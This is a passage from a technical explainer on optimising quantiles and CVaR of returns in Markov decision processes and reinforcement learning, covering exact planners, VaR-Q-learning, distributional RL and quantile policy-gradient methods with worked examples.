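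The whole curve of best quantiles is useful even to someone who ends up maximising the average. Li and colleagues compared it with the returns of the average-maximising policy in three random versions of the chain game. In one version, the two differed noticeably only at the very lowest quantiles. In another, the average-maximising policy fell well short of the best quantiles below the median, and in the third, the differences were small throughout. Where the gap is small, they recommend the average-maximising policy, since it has the best average and nearly the best quantiles.

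### When to start HIV treatment

Li and colleagues also applied the method to deciding when a patient with HIV should start antiretroviral therapy, which protects the immune system but can raise the long-term risk of heart disease. Their model follows women in the United States from age 20 to 90. Every six months, the patient either waits or starts lifelong treatment. The state consists of her age, her time on treatment and her CD4 count, a measure of immune strength that the model divides into seven bands. The return is measured in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year.

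In the model, a patient with a CD4 count between 200 and 300 has a 4.28% chance of dying of HIV within six months without treatment and a 1.03% chance with it. Above 500, the figures are 1.86% and 0.45%. Untreated patients lose about 35 CD4 cells per cubic millimetre every six months, while treated patients gain up to 100 at first. Against these benefits, the model includes a mortality multiplier of 2 for cardiovascular disease, and treatment slightly lowers quality of life in all but the two highest CD4 bands.

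The researchers solved the model at the 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 quantile levels. At every level, older patients and those with high CD4 counts tended to delay treatment. More risk-averse patients, who have a lower quantile level, delayed longer. For example, at age 60 and a CD4 count of 200, a risk-averse woman would wait, while a less risk-averse one would start treatment.

They then simulated 50,000 lives under the average-maximising policy for a 20-year-old with a CD4 count of 300 to 350. There was more room for improvement at the high quantiles than at the low ones, so in this problem a patient who worries about bad outcomes has less to gain from the quantile method than one who hopes for an unusually long life. The computed policies also switched back and forth between waiting and starting treatment near the boundary between the two. The World Health Organization has recommended treatment for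 everyone with HIV since 2015, whatever their CD4 count, so the study is better read as a demonstration of the method than as medical advice.

The patient's level changes as the plan proceeds. Suppose a woman with a CD4 count of 250 plans at level 0.2 and waits for six months. If she died in that time, she would certainly miss her target, so the planner counts death as a miss, which uses 0.0428 of the 0.2 allowance. If HIV were the only cause of death, her level after surviving would be (0.2 − 0.0428)/0.9572, or about 0.164. Surviving is good luck, but the lower level makes the rest of her plan more cautious.

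### Is time inconsistency a defect?

Someone who reconsiders the plan halfway through, using the original quantile level, will often want to change it. The plan is to gamble after a bad coin flip. But at that point the gamble has a 0.25-quantile of 0 and the safe option has a 0.25-quantile of 5, so someone who now maximises the 0.25-quantile takes the safe option.

After a good coin result, the safe option also has the higher 0.25-quantile, 15 against 10 for the gamble. So "always safe" is better than "always gamble" after either result, yet before the toss "always gamble" has the higher 0.25-quantile, 10 against 5. A risk measure that allows such reversals is called time-inconsistent.

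Li and colleagues object that this comparison fixes the level at 0.25 after the coin, whereas maximising a quantile over several steps means changing the level along the way. They prove a weaker form of consistency: if one policy is at least as good as another at every level after every first outcome, it is also at least as good at the start. The coin example doesn't violate this, because the gamble beats the safe option at levels above 0.4.

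*Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a result that risk measures are time-consistent in the ordinary sense only if they apply a static measure again at each step. The average meets this condition because an average of averages is still an average. The nested quantile also meets it, but has the drawbacks described above.

Whether the inconsistency is a defect depends on what the level refers to and who or what carries out the plan. A cloud provider that wants 99% of its customers to get good service cares about complete episodes, so it has no reason to demand 99% again partway through an episode that started badly. Its software will also follow the plan as written. Here the changing level just tracks how much of the failure allowance is left.

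It becomes a problem when people can intervene. If an operator resets the level to 0.25 after every coin, the 0.25-quantile of the return drops from 12 to 5. A patient might change doctors, or feel differently after a bad test result, and the quantile she was promised at the start would no longer hold. If such interventions are likely, a nested objective may be better from the start, since people will at least follow the plan. The value of the nested objective shouldn't be presented as a percentile of the whole return.

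### Why the same method fails for CVaR

Several groups have also built planning algorithms that split CVaR by levels, but Hau and colleagues show that these algorithms can give wrong answers however finely they divide the levels.

In their counterexample, α is 0.5 and the process starts in one of two equally likely states. One state always returns 10. In the other, the agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble that returns 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. If it takes the 0, the worst half of episodes all return 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half is made up of the 20% of all episodes that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, so the CVaR is −14. The best attainable CVaR is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

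CVaR equals the lowest average return that an imaginary adversary can produce by moving probability towards bad outcomes, within limits set by α. The agent must pick its policy before the adversary responds, and the faulty algorithms fail because they reverse this order. They let the agent gamble if the adversary puts a lot of weight on the state where the agent has a choice, and play safe otherwise, which no real policy can do.

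For a quantile, the planner rather than an adversary divides the failure allowance among the outcomes. Choosing the levels and choosing the actions are therefore both maximisations, and their order doesn't matter. This is an advantage of VaR over CVaR, regardless of which better describes risk.

The CVaR decomposition does give the right value for a fixed policy, which may be why the mistake went unnoticed. Hau and colleagues found that a published decomposition of a related measure, entropic value-at-risk, was wrong even for a fixed policy. Methods that add the reward collected so far to the state are unaffected. Li and colleagues extend their own method to CVaR, but they define it as the average of the returns above the quantile, so it doesn't measure the worst cases.

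### Fixing a target first

The oldest exact methods fix a target return and calculate how likely the agent is to reach it. Filar, Krass and Ross (1989), in *Percentile Objective Criteria in Limiting Average Markov Control Problems*, studied processes that run forever, where the return is the long-run average reward per step. They credit a 1983 paper by Filar with introducing the percentile criterion for such problems, and the full version of their work appeared in 1995.

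If the agent can get from any state to any other, it can obtain the best possible long-run average reward with certainty, because chance evens out over time. Optimising a percentile then has no advantage over optimising the average. The percentile matters only when the process can get stuck in different regions. Suppose a risky route leads with probability 0.85 to a region where the best average is 10, and otherwise to one where it is 1, while a safe route always leads to a region where it is 6. The highest average the agent can guarantee with probability at least 0.9 is 6, by taking the safe route. If the required probability is only 0.8, the risky route raises this to 10.

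To find the policy, Filar and colleagues change the reward for each step to 1 if the step is in a region whose best average reaches the target, and 0 otherwise. The long-run average of these new rewards is the probability of reaching the target, so ordinary planning can maximise it.

Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, apply the same idea to the total reward over a fixed number of steps. For a target λ, they minimise the probability that the return is λ or less. The agent keeps track of the remaining goal, which is λ minus the rewards collected so far, and pays a cost of 1 at the end if it hasn't exceeded the target. This is again an average that ordinary backward planning can handle. The best α-quantile is the smallest possible return λ for which even the best policy has

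$$P(R \le \lambda) \ge \alpha$$

In the coin example, the lowest achievable probability that the return is at most λ is 0 for λ = 0, 0.2 for λ = 5 and λ = 10, and 0.5 for λ = 12. The smallest λ at which this probability reaches 0.25 is 12, so the best 0.25-quantile is again 12.

The policy has to be computed using the next lower possible return, here 10, as the target. Minimising the chance of returning at most 10 makes the agent gamble after a bad coin and play safe after a good one. With 12 as the target, every action after a bad coin fails, so the agent has no reason to avoid the sure 5, and the quantile could fall to 5.

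Xia and Pan avoid trying every target by starting with any policy, computing its quantile, and looking for a policy that returns that amount or less with probability below α. Such a policy must have a higher quantile, so they repeat the process from there until no such policy exists, which means the current one is optimal. In the coin example, starting from "always safe", the quantile rises from 5 to 12. It may stop at 10 on the way, because several policies do equally well against a target of 5 and the search could pick any of them.

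Xia and Pan compared their method with Li and colleagues' algorithm on random problems with 50 steps, ten states, ten actions and integer rewards from 0 to 100, varying one of these at a time. The average running times were similar, but those of Xia and Pan's method varied much less, with a standard deviation about fifty times smaller in the tests that varied the number of steps.

They also treat a different objective, the quantile of the reward in a single step once the process has reached a steady state. The agent needs no memory of the past to optimise this. They optimised when to charge and discharge a battery in a model of a small electricity grid based on real wind and demand data. Even with the best policy for the 10th percentile, the grid had to buy at least 1.6 units of power in the worst tenth of periods. Solving a problem with 1,000 states and 1,000 actions took about 22 minutes,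 compared with an estimated 103 days for trying every target separately.

### Replacing the constraint with a random level

Li and colleagues' planner needs the probabilities $p_i$ to divide up the allowance. In their work on Q-learning, Hau and colleagues found an equivalent recursion without that step. Let $Q_t(s, \alpha, a)$ be the best α-quantile of the return over $t$ remaining steps if the agent begins with action $a$. Then

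$$Q_{t+1}(s,\alpha,a) = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_t(s', u, a')\Big]$$

where $s'$ is the random next state and $u$ is a level drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This is a nested quantile with the later levels drawn at random instead of fixed at α. It works because the random draw turns the staircase of best quantiles in the next state back into an ordinary distribution of returns.

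For the coin, a random level gives 5 with probability 0.4 and 12 with probability 0.6. Adding the coin's 0 or 10 gives 5, 12, 15 and 22 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. The 0.25-quantile of this distribution is 12, as before.

To update its level, the agent subtracts the reward it received from the value it was aiming for and, if there is discounting, divides by γ. It then moves to the lowest level at which the next state's value reaches that amount. After a bad coin it needs 12, which requires a level of 0.4 under the upper-quantile definition. After a good coin it needs only 2, so level 0 is enough. Because the recursion is a plain quantile of random outcomes, an agent can also estimate it from experience, without knowing the transition probabilities.

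## How can an agent learn quantile values from experience?

The exact planners need the environment's transition probabilities. An agent without them can still learn quantiles from its own experience, because a quantile, like a mean, is the value that minimises a certain average loss.

### Quantile regression

Suppose we guess that the α-quantile of a return is $x$ and then observe a return $R$. Quantile regression, a method more common in economics than in machine learning, gives the guess the loss

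$$\ell_\alpha(R - x) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(R - x) & \text{if } R \ge x \\ (1-\alpha)\,(x - R) & \text{if } R < x \end{cases}$$

At α = 0.25, a guess that is too high costs three times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. The best policy in the coin example returns 0 with probability 0.2, 12 with probability 0.3 and 15 with probability 0.5. The average losses for three guesses are:

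| Guess | Loss from lower returns | Loss from higher returns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 × (0.3 × 12 + 0.5 × 15) = 2.775 | 2.775 |
| 12 | 0.75 × 0.2 × 12 = 1.8 | 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.375 | 2.175 |
| 15 | 0.75 × (0.2 × 15 + 0.3 × 3) = 2.925 | 0 | 2.925 |

Between these points the loss changes in a straight line, so the minimum is at 12, which is the 0.25-quantile.

The agent can learn from one return at a time. It raises its guess by α times a small step size when a return is above the guess, and lowers it by 1 − α times the step size when a return is below. At α = 0.25, three rises cancel one fall. If the guess is just under 12, only 20% of returns are below it, so it rises on average. If the guess is just over 12, 50% of returns are below it, so it falls on average. The guess therefore settles near 12. How far each return is from the guess doesn't affect the size of the update.

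This procedure estimates a quantile for a fixed policy. Finding a better policy takes more work.

### QR-DQN and IQN

Q-learning, a standard algorithm for maximising the average return, keeps a table with an estimate of that average for every state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the state and action just experienced towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state, so the agent can learn before the episode ends. DQN does the same with a neural network instead of a table.

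Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, replaced the single estimate for each action with N estimates, one for each of N evenly spaced quantile levels. They called the resulting algorithm QR-DQN. When an action brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, QR-DQN learns from it in three steps:

1. For each action available in $s'$, average its N quantile estimates. Pick the action with the highest average.
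2. Discount the N estimates of that action and add $r$ to each. The results stand for N equally likely returns.
3. Use these N values as samples in quantile regression to adjust each of the N estimates for the action just taken.

The paper's formula for the loss is correct, but the sentence describing it reverses the weights on overestimates and underestimates.

For a fixed policy, Dabney and colleagues prove that repeating the last two steps leads to a unique set of estimates. These only approximate the true quantiles, because the agent keeps just N numbers per action. They tested the fixed-policy version with 32 estimates in a small grid world with random gusts of wind. Over 10,000 episodes, its estimates approached the distribution of returns measured in 1,000 separate episodes.

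They also trained QR-DQN on 57 Atari video games with N = 200. Its median score was 211% of a human player's, compared with 79% for DQN and 178% for C51, the earlier distributional algorithm by Bellemare, Dabney and Munos. C51 learns the probabilities of a fixed list of possible returns, so its designer has to know the range of returns in advance. QR-DQN avoids this requirement by fixing the probabilities and learning the returns instead.

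A year later, *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) removed the fixed levels. Its network, IQN, takes a level between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs the quantile at that level. Training uses randomly drawn levels, so the detail of the learned distribution depends on the size of the network and the amount of training rather than on N. *Fully Parameterized Quantile Function for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) added a second network, trained to pick which levels to estimate. The resulting algorithm outperformed earlier distributional algorithms on 55 Atari games.

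These algorithms normally choose the action with the highest mean return. A QR-DQN agent may accurately estimate the 10th percentile of every action's return, but it averages all its quantiles before acting, so it is risk-neutral. Its high Atari scores show that learning the distribution helps an agent maximise its average return, but they are not evidence that QR-DQN is cautious.

### Picking the best quantile in each state

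The obvious change is to pick the action with the highest α-quantile in every state. IQN makes such rules easy to use because the agent can average quantiles over any range of levels, such as those up to 0.1 for CVaR.

This does not maximise the quantile or the CVaR of the whole episode. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, proved this for CVaR with an example that also works for quantiles. Take α = 0.25 and an episode with two steps. The first step gives a reward of 0 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6, whatever the agent does. The agent then chooses between a certain reward of 0.05 and a gamble with the same rewards and probabilities as the first step.

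On its own, the gamble has a 0.25-quantile of 0, so an agent following the per-state rule takes the sure 0.05. Its return is 0.05 in 40% of episodes and 1.05 in the rest, which gives a 0.25-quantile of 0.05. An agent that always gambles gets 0 only if both steps pay nothing, which has a probability of 0.16, so the 0.25-quantile of its return is 1.

In the coin example, the agent had to remember what the coin paid, but here it can always gamble without remembering anything. This is optimal because 40% of episodes start with a 0 and can't return more than 1. The per-state rule still doesn't find this policy, because it evaluates the gamble without the first payment, which often makes up for a loss.

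The per-state rule passes the whole distribution back and uses a quantile only to choose between actions, so it differs from the nested objective too. Lim and Malik show that, for CVaR, this rule can miss the best policy under both the nested and the static objective.

In one of their experiments, an agent chooses three times in a row between a risky reward, normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a safer one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. For the last choice alone, the safer reward has the higher CVaR at levels up to about 0.83. Over the whole episode, good and bad rewards partly cancel, so always taking the risky reward is better at levels above about 0.63. Between these two levels, the per-state rule is too cautious at the end of the episode.

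Lim and Malik also trained agents on the Atari game Asterix for 30 million steps, with three seeds. Agents using the per-state rule at the 0.25 level had a lower average return and a lower CVaR than risk-neutral agents. The researchers think longer training might change this.

Lim and Malik's remedy for CVaR gives the agent a target return. The agent subtracts each reward from the target and picks the action with the smallest average shortfall below what remains. This did better than the per-state rule on the three-decision problem, on Asterix, and on deciding when to exercise stock options, which they tested on real prices from 2016 to 2019. But the method stores only one return distribution for each state and action, whatever the remaining target. In general, that is not enough to find the best policy, and they leave open whether the learning process always converges.

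### Learning the target

Before any of this work on risk, Gilbert and Weng (2016) proposed what they believed was the first algorithm to learn a policy for a quantile objective, in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*. In their setting, every episode ends in one of a finite number of outcomes, ranked from worst to best. The outcomes don't need numerical values, so the method also works with feedback such as "bad", "good" and "excellent".

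Like the planners that fix a target first, Gilbert and Weng's algorithm maximises the chance of reaching a target. It learns a policy for the current target quickly, with a form of Q-learning, and adjusts the target slowly. They tried it on a model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*

Hau and colleagues point out that Gilbert and Weng showed convergence only by experiment. Despite the restriction to ranked end states, a problem with rewards along the way fits the format if the state includes the reward collected so far. But this can make the number of states very large.

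### VaR-Q-learning

In Hau and colleagues' algorithm, VaR-Q-learning, the agent tracks a quantile level instead of a target. The algorithm applies quantile regression to samples to estimate their planning recursion, which draws the next state's level at random.

A computer can't store a value for every level between 0 and 1, so the algorithm uses a grid of J levels: 0, 1/J, 2/J and so on up to (J − 1)/J. It keeps a value $q_t(s, j, a)$ for each number of remaining steps $t$, state $s$, grid level $j/J$ and action $a$. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives $r$ and arrives in $s'$, the algorithm does the following:

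1. For each grid level $j'/J$, it looks up the value of the best action in $s'$ at that level.
2. It discounts these J values and adds $r$ to each, which gives J equally likely samples.
3. It uses the samples to adjust $q_t(s, j, a)$ by quantile regression at level $j/J$.

As a formula, with step size β,

$$q_t(s,j,a) \leftarrow q_t(s,j,a) + \frac{\beta}{J} \sum_{j'=0}^{J-1} \partial\ell_{j/J}\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} q_{t-1}(s',j',a') - q_t(s,j,a)\Big)$$

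Here $\partial\ell_\alpha$ is the slope of the loss. For the plain quantile loss, it is α when the sample is above the current value and −(1 − α) when it is below.

The important difference from IQN is that VaR-Q-learning picks an action in $s'$ separately for each level, while IQN picks one action and uses its quantiles at all levels. In Lim and Malik's example, the best choice at the second step is the sure 0.05 at levels below 0.4 and the gamble above that. With a fine grid, about 40% of the looked-up values are therefore 0.05 and the rest are 1. Adding the first payment gives 0.05 with probability 0.16, 1 with probability 0.24, 1.05 with probability 0.24 and 2 with probability 0.36. The 0.25-quantile of this distribution is 1, which is the best attainable.

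When it acts, the agent updates its level as in exact planning, but only to levels on the grid. Here, if the first reward is 0, it moves to a level of about 0.4 and gambles. If the first reward is 1, it drops to level 0 and takes the sure 0.05. If no grid level gives the amount it needs, the agent moves to the highest one. Hau and colleagues also allow a tiny tolerance in the comparison, because a rounding error could otherwise send the agent to the wrong level.

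The level affects which action the agent chooses but not what happens after that action, so a single observed step can update the values at every level. Lim and Malik warn that an agent learning directly with a target in its state may have to go through the same step many times with different targets.

### The grid and the loss

Using a grid introduces an error, but Hau and colleagues show how to bound it. A planner that always rounds levels down to the grid computes values that are never above the true best quantiles, while one that always rounds up computes values that are never below them. A policy that follows the lower values is certain to reach at least the quantile they indicate. The upper values give no such guarantee, and in some of the tests the policy based on them fell short even of the lower bound. The gap between the bounds narrowed as they raised J from 16 to 256 and then 4,096.

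The plain quantile loss has a different problem, which is that more than one value can minimise it. If returns of −1 and 1 are equally likely, every number from −1 to 1 is a valid median and has the same average loss at α = 0.5, so the estimate can drift anywhere in that range. Such ties are common on the grid. If an action always leads to the same next state, the J samples each have a weight of 1/J, so the quantile at level $j/J$ can lie anywhere between two neighbouring samples.

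QR-DQN and IQN use a smoothed version, the Huber loss, which replaces the sharp corner at zero with a parabola of half-width κ. This doesn't remove the ties. In the example with −1 and 1, the Huber loss with κ = 0.5 is flat from −0.5 to 0.5, because the slope is constant on each side beyond the parabola and the slopes from the two values cancel.

Hau and colleagues therefore use what they call a soft quantile loss, whose slope keeps growing with distance. For a sample that is δ above the estimate, the slope is

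$$\partial\ell^{\kappa}_\alpha(\delta) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,\delta/\kappa & \text{if } 0 \le \delta < \kappa \\ \alpha\,\big(1 + \kappa(\delta - \kappa)\big) & \text{if } \delta \ge \kappa \end{cases}$$

For a sample below the estimate, the formula is the same except for a minus sign and 1 − α in place of α. Distant samples now move the estimate slightly more than near ones, so the loss has exactly one minimum, at 0 in this example. The minimum is generally not exactly at the quantile, but the error is small when κ is close to 0.

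### What Hau and colleagues prove

Their theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps. The agent has to keep updating the value of every combination of state, action, level and remaining time, with step sizes that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. The stored values then converge, with probability 1, to the unique solution of the recursion with the grid and the soft loss, even without discounting.

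Hau and colleagues describe VaR-Q-learning as the first method that provably optimises the VaR of the return without a model of the environment. But their theorem applies to an approximation of that problem, which becomes more accurate with a finer grid and a smaller κ. The theorem also doesn't establish how many samples the agent needs. They leave to future work a convergence proof for the plain loss and problems with continuous states or no time limit.

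### Tests on seven small problems

Hau and colleagues compared several kinds of policy at the 0.25 level on seven standard test problems, each with 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.9. They ran every policy for 10,000 episodes and measured the 0.25-quantile of its returns. For this comparison they computed the policies from known transition probabilities, using a grid of 4,096 levels, so the results test the recursion and the level tracking but not learning from samples.

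| Problem | Policy that tracks its level | Best quantile in each state | Nested quantile | Risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walk | −9.11 | −9.20 | −86.10 | −9.72 |
| Inventory 1 | 237.05 | 234.75 | 202.49 | 234.60 |
| Inventory 2 | 968.31 | 953.00 | 953.00 | 957.45 |
| Machine replacement | −2.84 | −18.21 | −20.00 | −2.95 |
| Population management | −14,348.60 | −14,348.60 | −14,348.60 | −15,077.83 |
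| River swim | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.8 |
| Gambler's ruin | 4.78 | 0 | 0 | 3.14 |

The policy that tracks its level was the best in every problem, though it tied with both other quantile rules in population management and river swim. Its gain over the risk-neutral policy was about 50% in river swim and gambler's ruin, around 5% in cliff walk and population management, about 4% in machine replacement and only 1% in the two inventory problems. A designer with a problem like the inventory ones may reasonably decide that a 1% gain isn't worth the extra computation.

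In machine replacement, the bounds show that the best attainable quantile lies between −2.85 and −2.79. The level-tracking policy is therefore within about 0.05 of the optimum, and no method could have beaten the risk-neutral policy by much more than the level-tracking policy did.

A poorly chosen quantile rule can lower the quantile it is meant to improve. The per-state rule had a lower 0.25-quantile than the risk-neutral policy in three of the seven problems, and the nested rule did in five. In machine replacement, switching from the average to the per-state rule would have lowered the 0.25-quantile from −2.95 to −18.21. Hau and colleagues repeated the comparison at levels from 0.05 to 0.95 and found a similar pattern.

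A separate experiment tested learning from samples, with 256 levels. After 20,000 rounds, the learned values were close to the planned values in all seven problems, and the learned policies performed about as well as the planned ones. This held for every κ tested, including κ = 0, which gives the plain loss. The soft loss may therefore matter more for the proof than in practice, at least on problems like these.

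Learning was easier in the experiment than it would be for most agents because the researchers drew one transition for every state and action in each round, which is possible with a simulator. An agent in a real environment has to reach the rare states itself, and a low quantile can depend heavily on what happens there.

### Beyond tables

VaR-Q-learning stores its values in a table, which quickly becomes large. A problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and 256 levels needs 256 million entries. Hau and colleagues left the remaining time out of the table in their learning experiment to save computation, although the theorem assumes it is included.

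They also sketch a version that draws a few random levels for the next state instead of going through the whole grid. This version is very close to IQN, whose network accepts any level as an input. In principle, IQN could be adapted by choosing the next action separately for each drawn level and tracking the level during play, but the convergence proof would not carry over to the neural network. Alipour-Vaezi and Khodadadian's 2026 method extends to neural networks differently, by averaging the quantiles just below α.

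Much of the newer work on quantile networks aims to estimate the return distribution more accurately. For instance, a network can output a 10th percentile that is higher than its 20th. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) mentions variants that prevent this. It also mentions a 2025 network that learns quantiles together with expectiles, which are similar quantities based on squared errors, and that provably converges to the true distribution with enough of both. More accurate estimates would help any of the methods above, but they don't fix the problem with the per-state rule. In Lim and Malik's example, an agent following that rule takes the sure 0.05 even when its estimate of every distribution is exact.

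## How can a neural-network policy be trained directly on a quantile?

VaR-Q-learning gets its policy from a table of values, which becomes unmanageable in large problems. A policy-gradient method avoids the table by adjusting the parameters θ of a policy network. A single episode doesn't give an unbiased estimate of a quantile's gradient, but the definition of a quantile leads to a usable substitute.

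### The gradient of a quantile

Let $F(r;\theta)$ be the probability that the policy with parameters θ returns $r$ or less, and let $f(r;\theta)$ be the density of its returns. If the return distribution is continuous, the α-quantile $q(\theta)$ satisfies

$$F(q(\theta);\theta) = \alpha$$

for every θ. A small change in θ affects the left side in two ways. It changes the probability of ending at or below a fixed return, and it moves the quantile. Since the left side has to stay at α, the two effects cancel:

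$$\nabla_\theta F(r;\theta)\big|_{r=q} + f(q;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta q = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nabla_\theta q = -\frac{\nabla_\theta F(r;\theta)}{f(r;\theta)}\bigg|_{r=q}$$

Suppose the 10th percentile is 70 and a small change to the policy lowers the probability of a return of 70 or less by 0.01. If the density of the return at 70 is 0.002 per unit, the 10th percentile rises by about 0.01/0.002 = 5.

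The numerator is easy to estimate. The probability of returning $r$ or less is the average of an indicator, written $\mathbf{1}\{R \le r\}$, that equals 1 when the return is at most $r$ and 0 otherwise. So the usual policy gradient applies, with the indicator in place of the return:

$$\nabla_\theta F(r;\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{R \le r\} \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

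Jiang and colleagues point out two remaining difficulties. The formula depends on the quantile, which is unknown and moves whenever θ changes, and on the density, which usually has no closed-form expression.

### QPO: two updates at different speeds

Their algorithm, Quantile-Based Policy Optimization or QPO, leaves the density out. The density is a single positive number that divides every component of the gradient, so dropping it changes the length of the step but not its direction. QPO handles the unknown quantile by keeping a running estimate $q_k$. After episode $k$, with return $R_k$, it makes two updates:

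$$q_{k+1} = q_k + \beta_k\big(\alpha - \mathbf{1}\{R_k \le q_k\}\big)$$

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k\,\mathbf{1}\{R_k \le q_k\} \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The first update is the quantile-regression rule from the previous section. The second update makes an episode's actions less likely if its return was at or below the estimated quantile, and otherwise does nothing. The step size $\eta_k$ must shrink faster than $\beta_k$, so that the policy changes slowly enough for the quantile estimate to keep up. If an update takes θ outside its allowed range, the algorithm moves θ back to the edge of that range.

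For example, let an agent make one decision per episode, between a gamble and a safer action, both with noisy returns. Its policy has a single parameter θ and gambles with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of the log-probability is then $1-p$ after a gamble and $-p$ after the safe action. Take α = 0.25, start with θ = 0 and an estimated quantile of 4, and use unrealistically large step sizes of 1 for the quantile and 0.2 for θ:

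| Episode | Action | Return | Quantile estimate before | Quantile estimate after | θ after | Probability of gambling after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gamble | 1.2 | 4.00 | 3.25 | −0.100 | 0.475 |
| 2 | Safe | 5.1 | 3.25 | 3.50 | −0.100 | 0.475 |
| 3 | Safe | 3.4 | 3.50 | 2.75 | −0.005 | 0.499 |

The first episode returns less than 4, so the estimate falls by 0.75 and θ falls by 0.2 × 0.5. The second returns more than the estimate, so the estimate rises by 0.25 and the policy doesn't change. In the third, the safe action happens to return no more than the estimate and becomes less likely, which almost undoes the first update to θ. Such chance effects average out over many episodes. For a given quantile estimate, the gamble becomes less likely on average exactly when its return is at or below the estimate more often than the safe action's is.

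The size of a bad return does not affect either update. If the first episode had returned −1,000,000, every later number in the table would be the same. Training with QPO at the 0.1 level therefore discourages policy C's losses of 1000 no more than it would discourage losses of 10.

Dropping the density has an odd benefit in tasks where each episode returns 0 or 1. The 10th percentile in these tasks stays at 0 until the success rate passes 90%, so its exact gradient is zero below that rate. QPO's estimate of the percentile fluctuates around 0, and whenever it is at 0 or slightly above, a failure makes the actions that led to it less likely. This pushes the agent towards success, which the exact gradient wouldn't do. Jiang and colleagues' theory assumes continuous returns, so it doesn't cover this case.

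An earlier version of the algorithm, in *Quantile-Based Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Hu and Peng, 2022), did divide by an estimate of the density to speed up the search. It ran a batch of episodes between updates and estimated the density from their returns, for instance by replacing the indicator's sudden jump with a smooth curve.

In both versions, the policy takes only the current state as input. In the coin example from the section on planning, such a policy can't get the 0.25-quantile above 10, while one that also uses the coin's result reaches 12. A designer can remove this limit by adding the reward collected so far to the network's input, but this makes the learning problem larger.

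### QPPO: more updates from each episode

QPO uses each episode for one small update and then throws it away. QPPO, its faster variant, borrows several techniques from PPO.

QPPO first runs a full episode of $T$ steps. Then, for each length $l$ from $T_0$ to $T$, taken in random order, it treats the first $l$ steps as a separate episode. It keeps a different quantile estimate for each length. With $T = 100$ and $T_0 = 81$, one full episode gives 20 updates.

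The policy changes during these updates, but the episode came from the old policy. QPPO corrects for this with an importance weight, which is the probability of the episode's actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. These weights can become extreme. If the new policy makes each of 90 actions just 1% more likely, the weight is about 2.4.

QPPO therefore also clips the weight. With a clipping range of 0.2, once the new policy has made a bad episode 20% less likely than before, the objective gives no incentive to reduce its probability further. Clipping limits the variance but biases the gradient. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues had clipped each action's ratio separately, instead of the product of the ratios over the whole episode.

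The last addition is a baseline, a second network that predicts from the starting state how likely an episode is to end at or below its quantile. If α is 0.25 and the prediction is accurate, an episode at or below the quantile gets a weight of −0.75 and one above it gets +0.25. The baseline doesn't change the average gradient before clipping, but it lets the agent also learn from episodes above the quantile, by making their actions slightly more likely.

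Truncation changes the objective, because the agent now maximises the average of the quantiles at all the lengths used. Jiang and colleagues prove that, if no single reward is larger than $C$ in size, this lowers the best attainable quantile of the full return by at most

$$\frac{2}{T - T_0 + 1}\cdot\frac{\gamma^{T_0}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot C$$

With $T = 100$, $T_0 = 81$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is about 0.002 times $C$, which is negligible. With the more common discount factor of 0.99, it is 443 times $C$, which guarantees nothing because returns in such a problem can differ by at most 127 times $C$. Truncation also works poorly for tasks that give a reward only at the end, since the shortened episodes all have a return of 0.

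### When QPO converges

Jiang and colleagues prove that QPO reaches the best parameters with probability 1 under several conditions. The return distribution must vary smoothly with θ, and the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities must be bounded. The step sizes must sum to infinity, their squares must have a finite sum, and the ratio $\eta_k/\beta_k$ must go to 0. For example, $\beta_k = k^{-0.6}$ and $\eta_k = k^{-0.9}$ satisfy these step-size conditions.

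The most demanding condition is that the quantile, as a function of θ, has a single peak. The paper's wording is "strictly convex", but a unique maximum requires a strictly concave function. Neural networks don't generally meet the single-peak condition. When it fails, the researchers expect QPO to end up at a local maximum, a policy that no small change can improve but may be far from the best one.

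With further assumptions, they also bound the speed of convergence. For the step sizes above, the bound on the mean squared error of θ shrinks as $k^{-0.6}$, so reducing the bound to a tenth takes about 46 times as many episodes.

The experiments don't follow the theorem's conditions on step sizes either. To make tuning easier, Jiang and colleagues let both step sizes shrink exponentially. The step sizes then have a finite sum, so in principle the policy could stop changing before it reaches any local maximum.

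### An experiment in which the average is no help

To separate the two objectives completely, Jiang and colleagues built a task in which every policy has the same average return. At each of 20 steps, the agent sees the numbers 1, 4 and 9 in random order and picks one. If it picks $s$, the reward is equally likely to be anywhere between $-s$ and $s$. The average return is therefore always 0, but picking smaller numbers makes the return vary less. Without discounting, the 0.25-quantile of the return is about −10 for an agent that picks at random and about −1.7 for one that always picks the 1.

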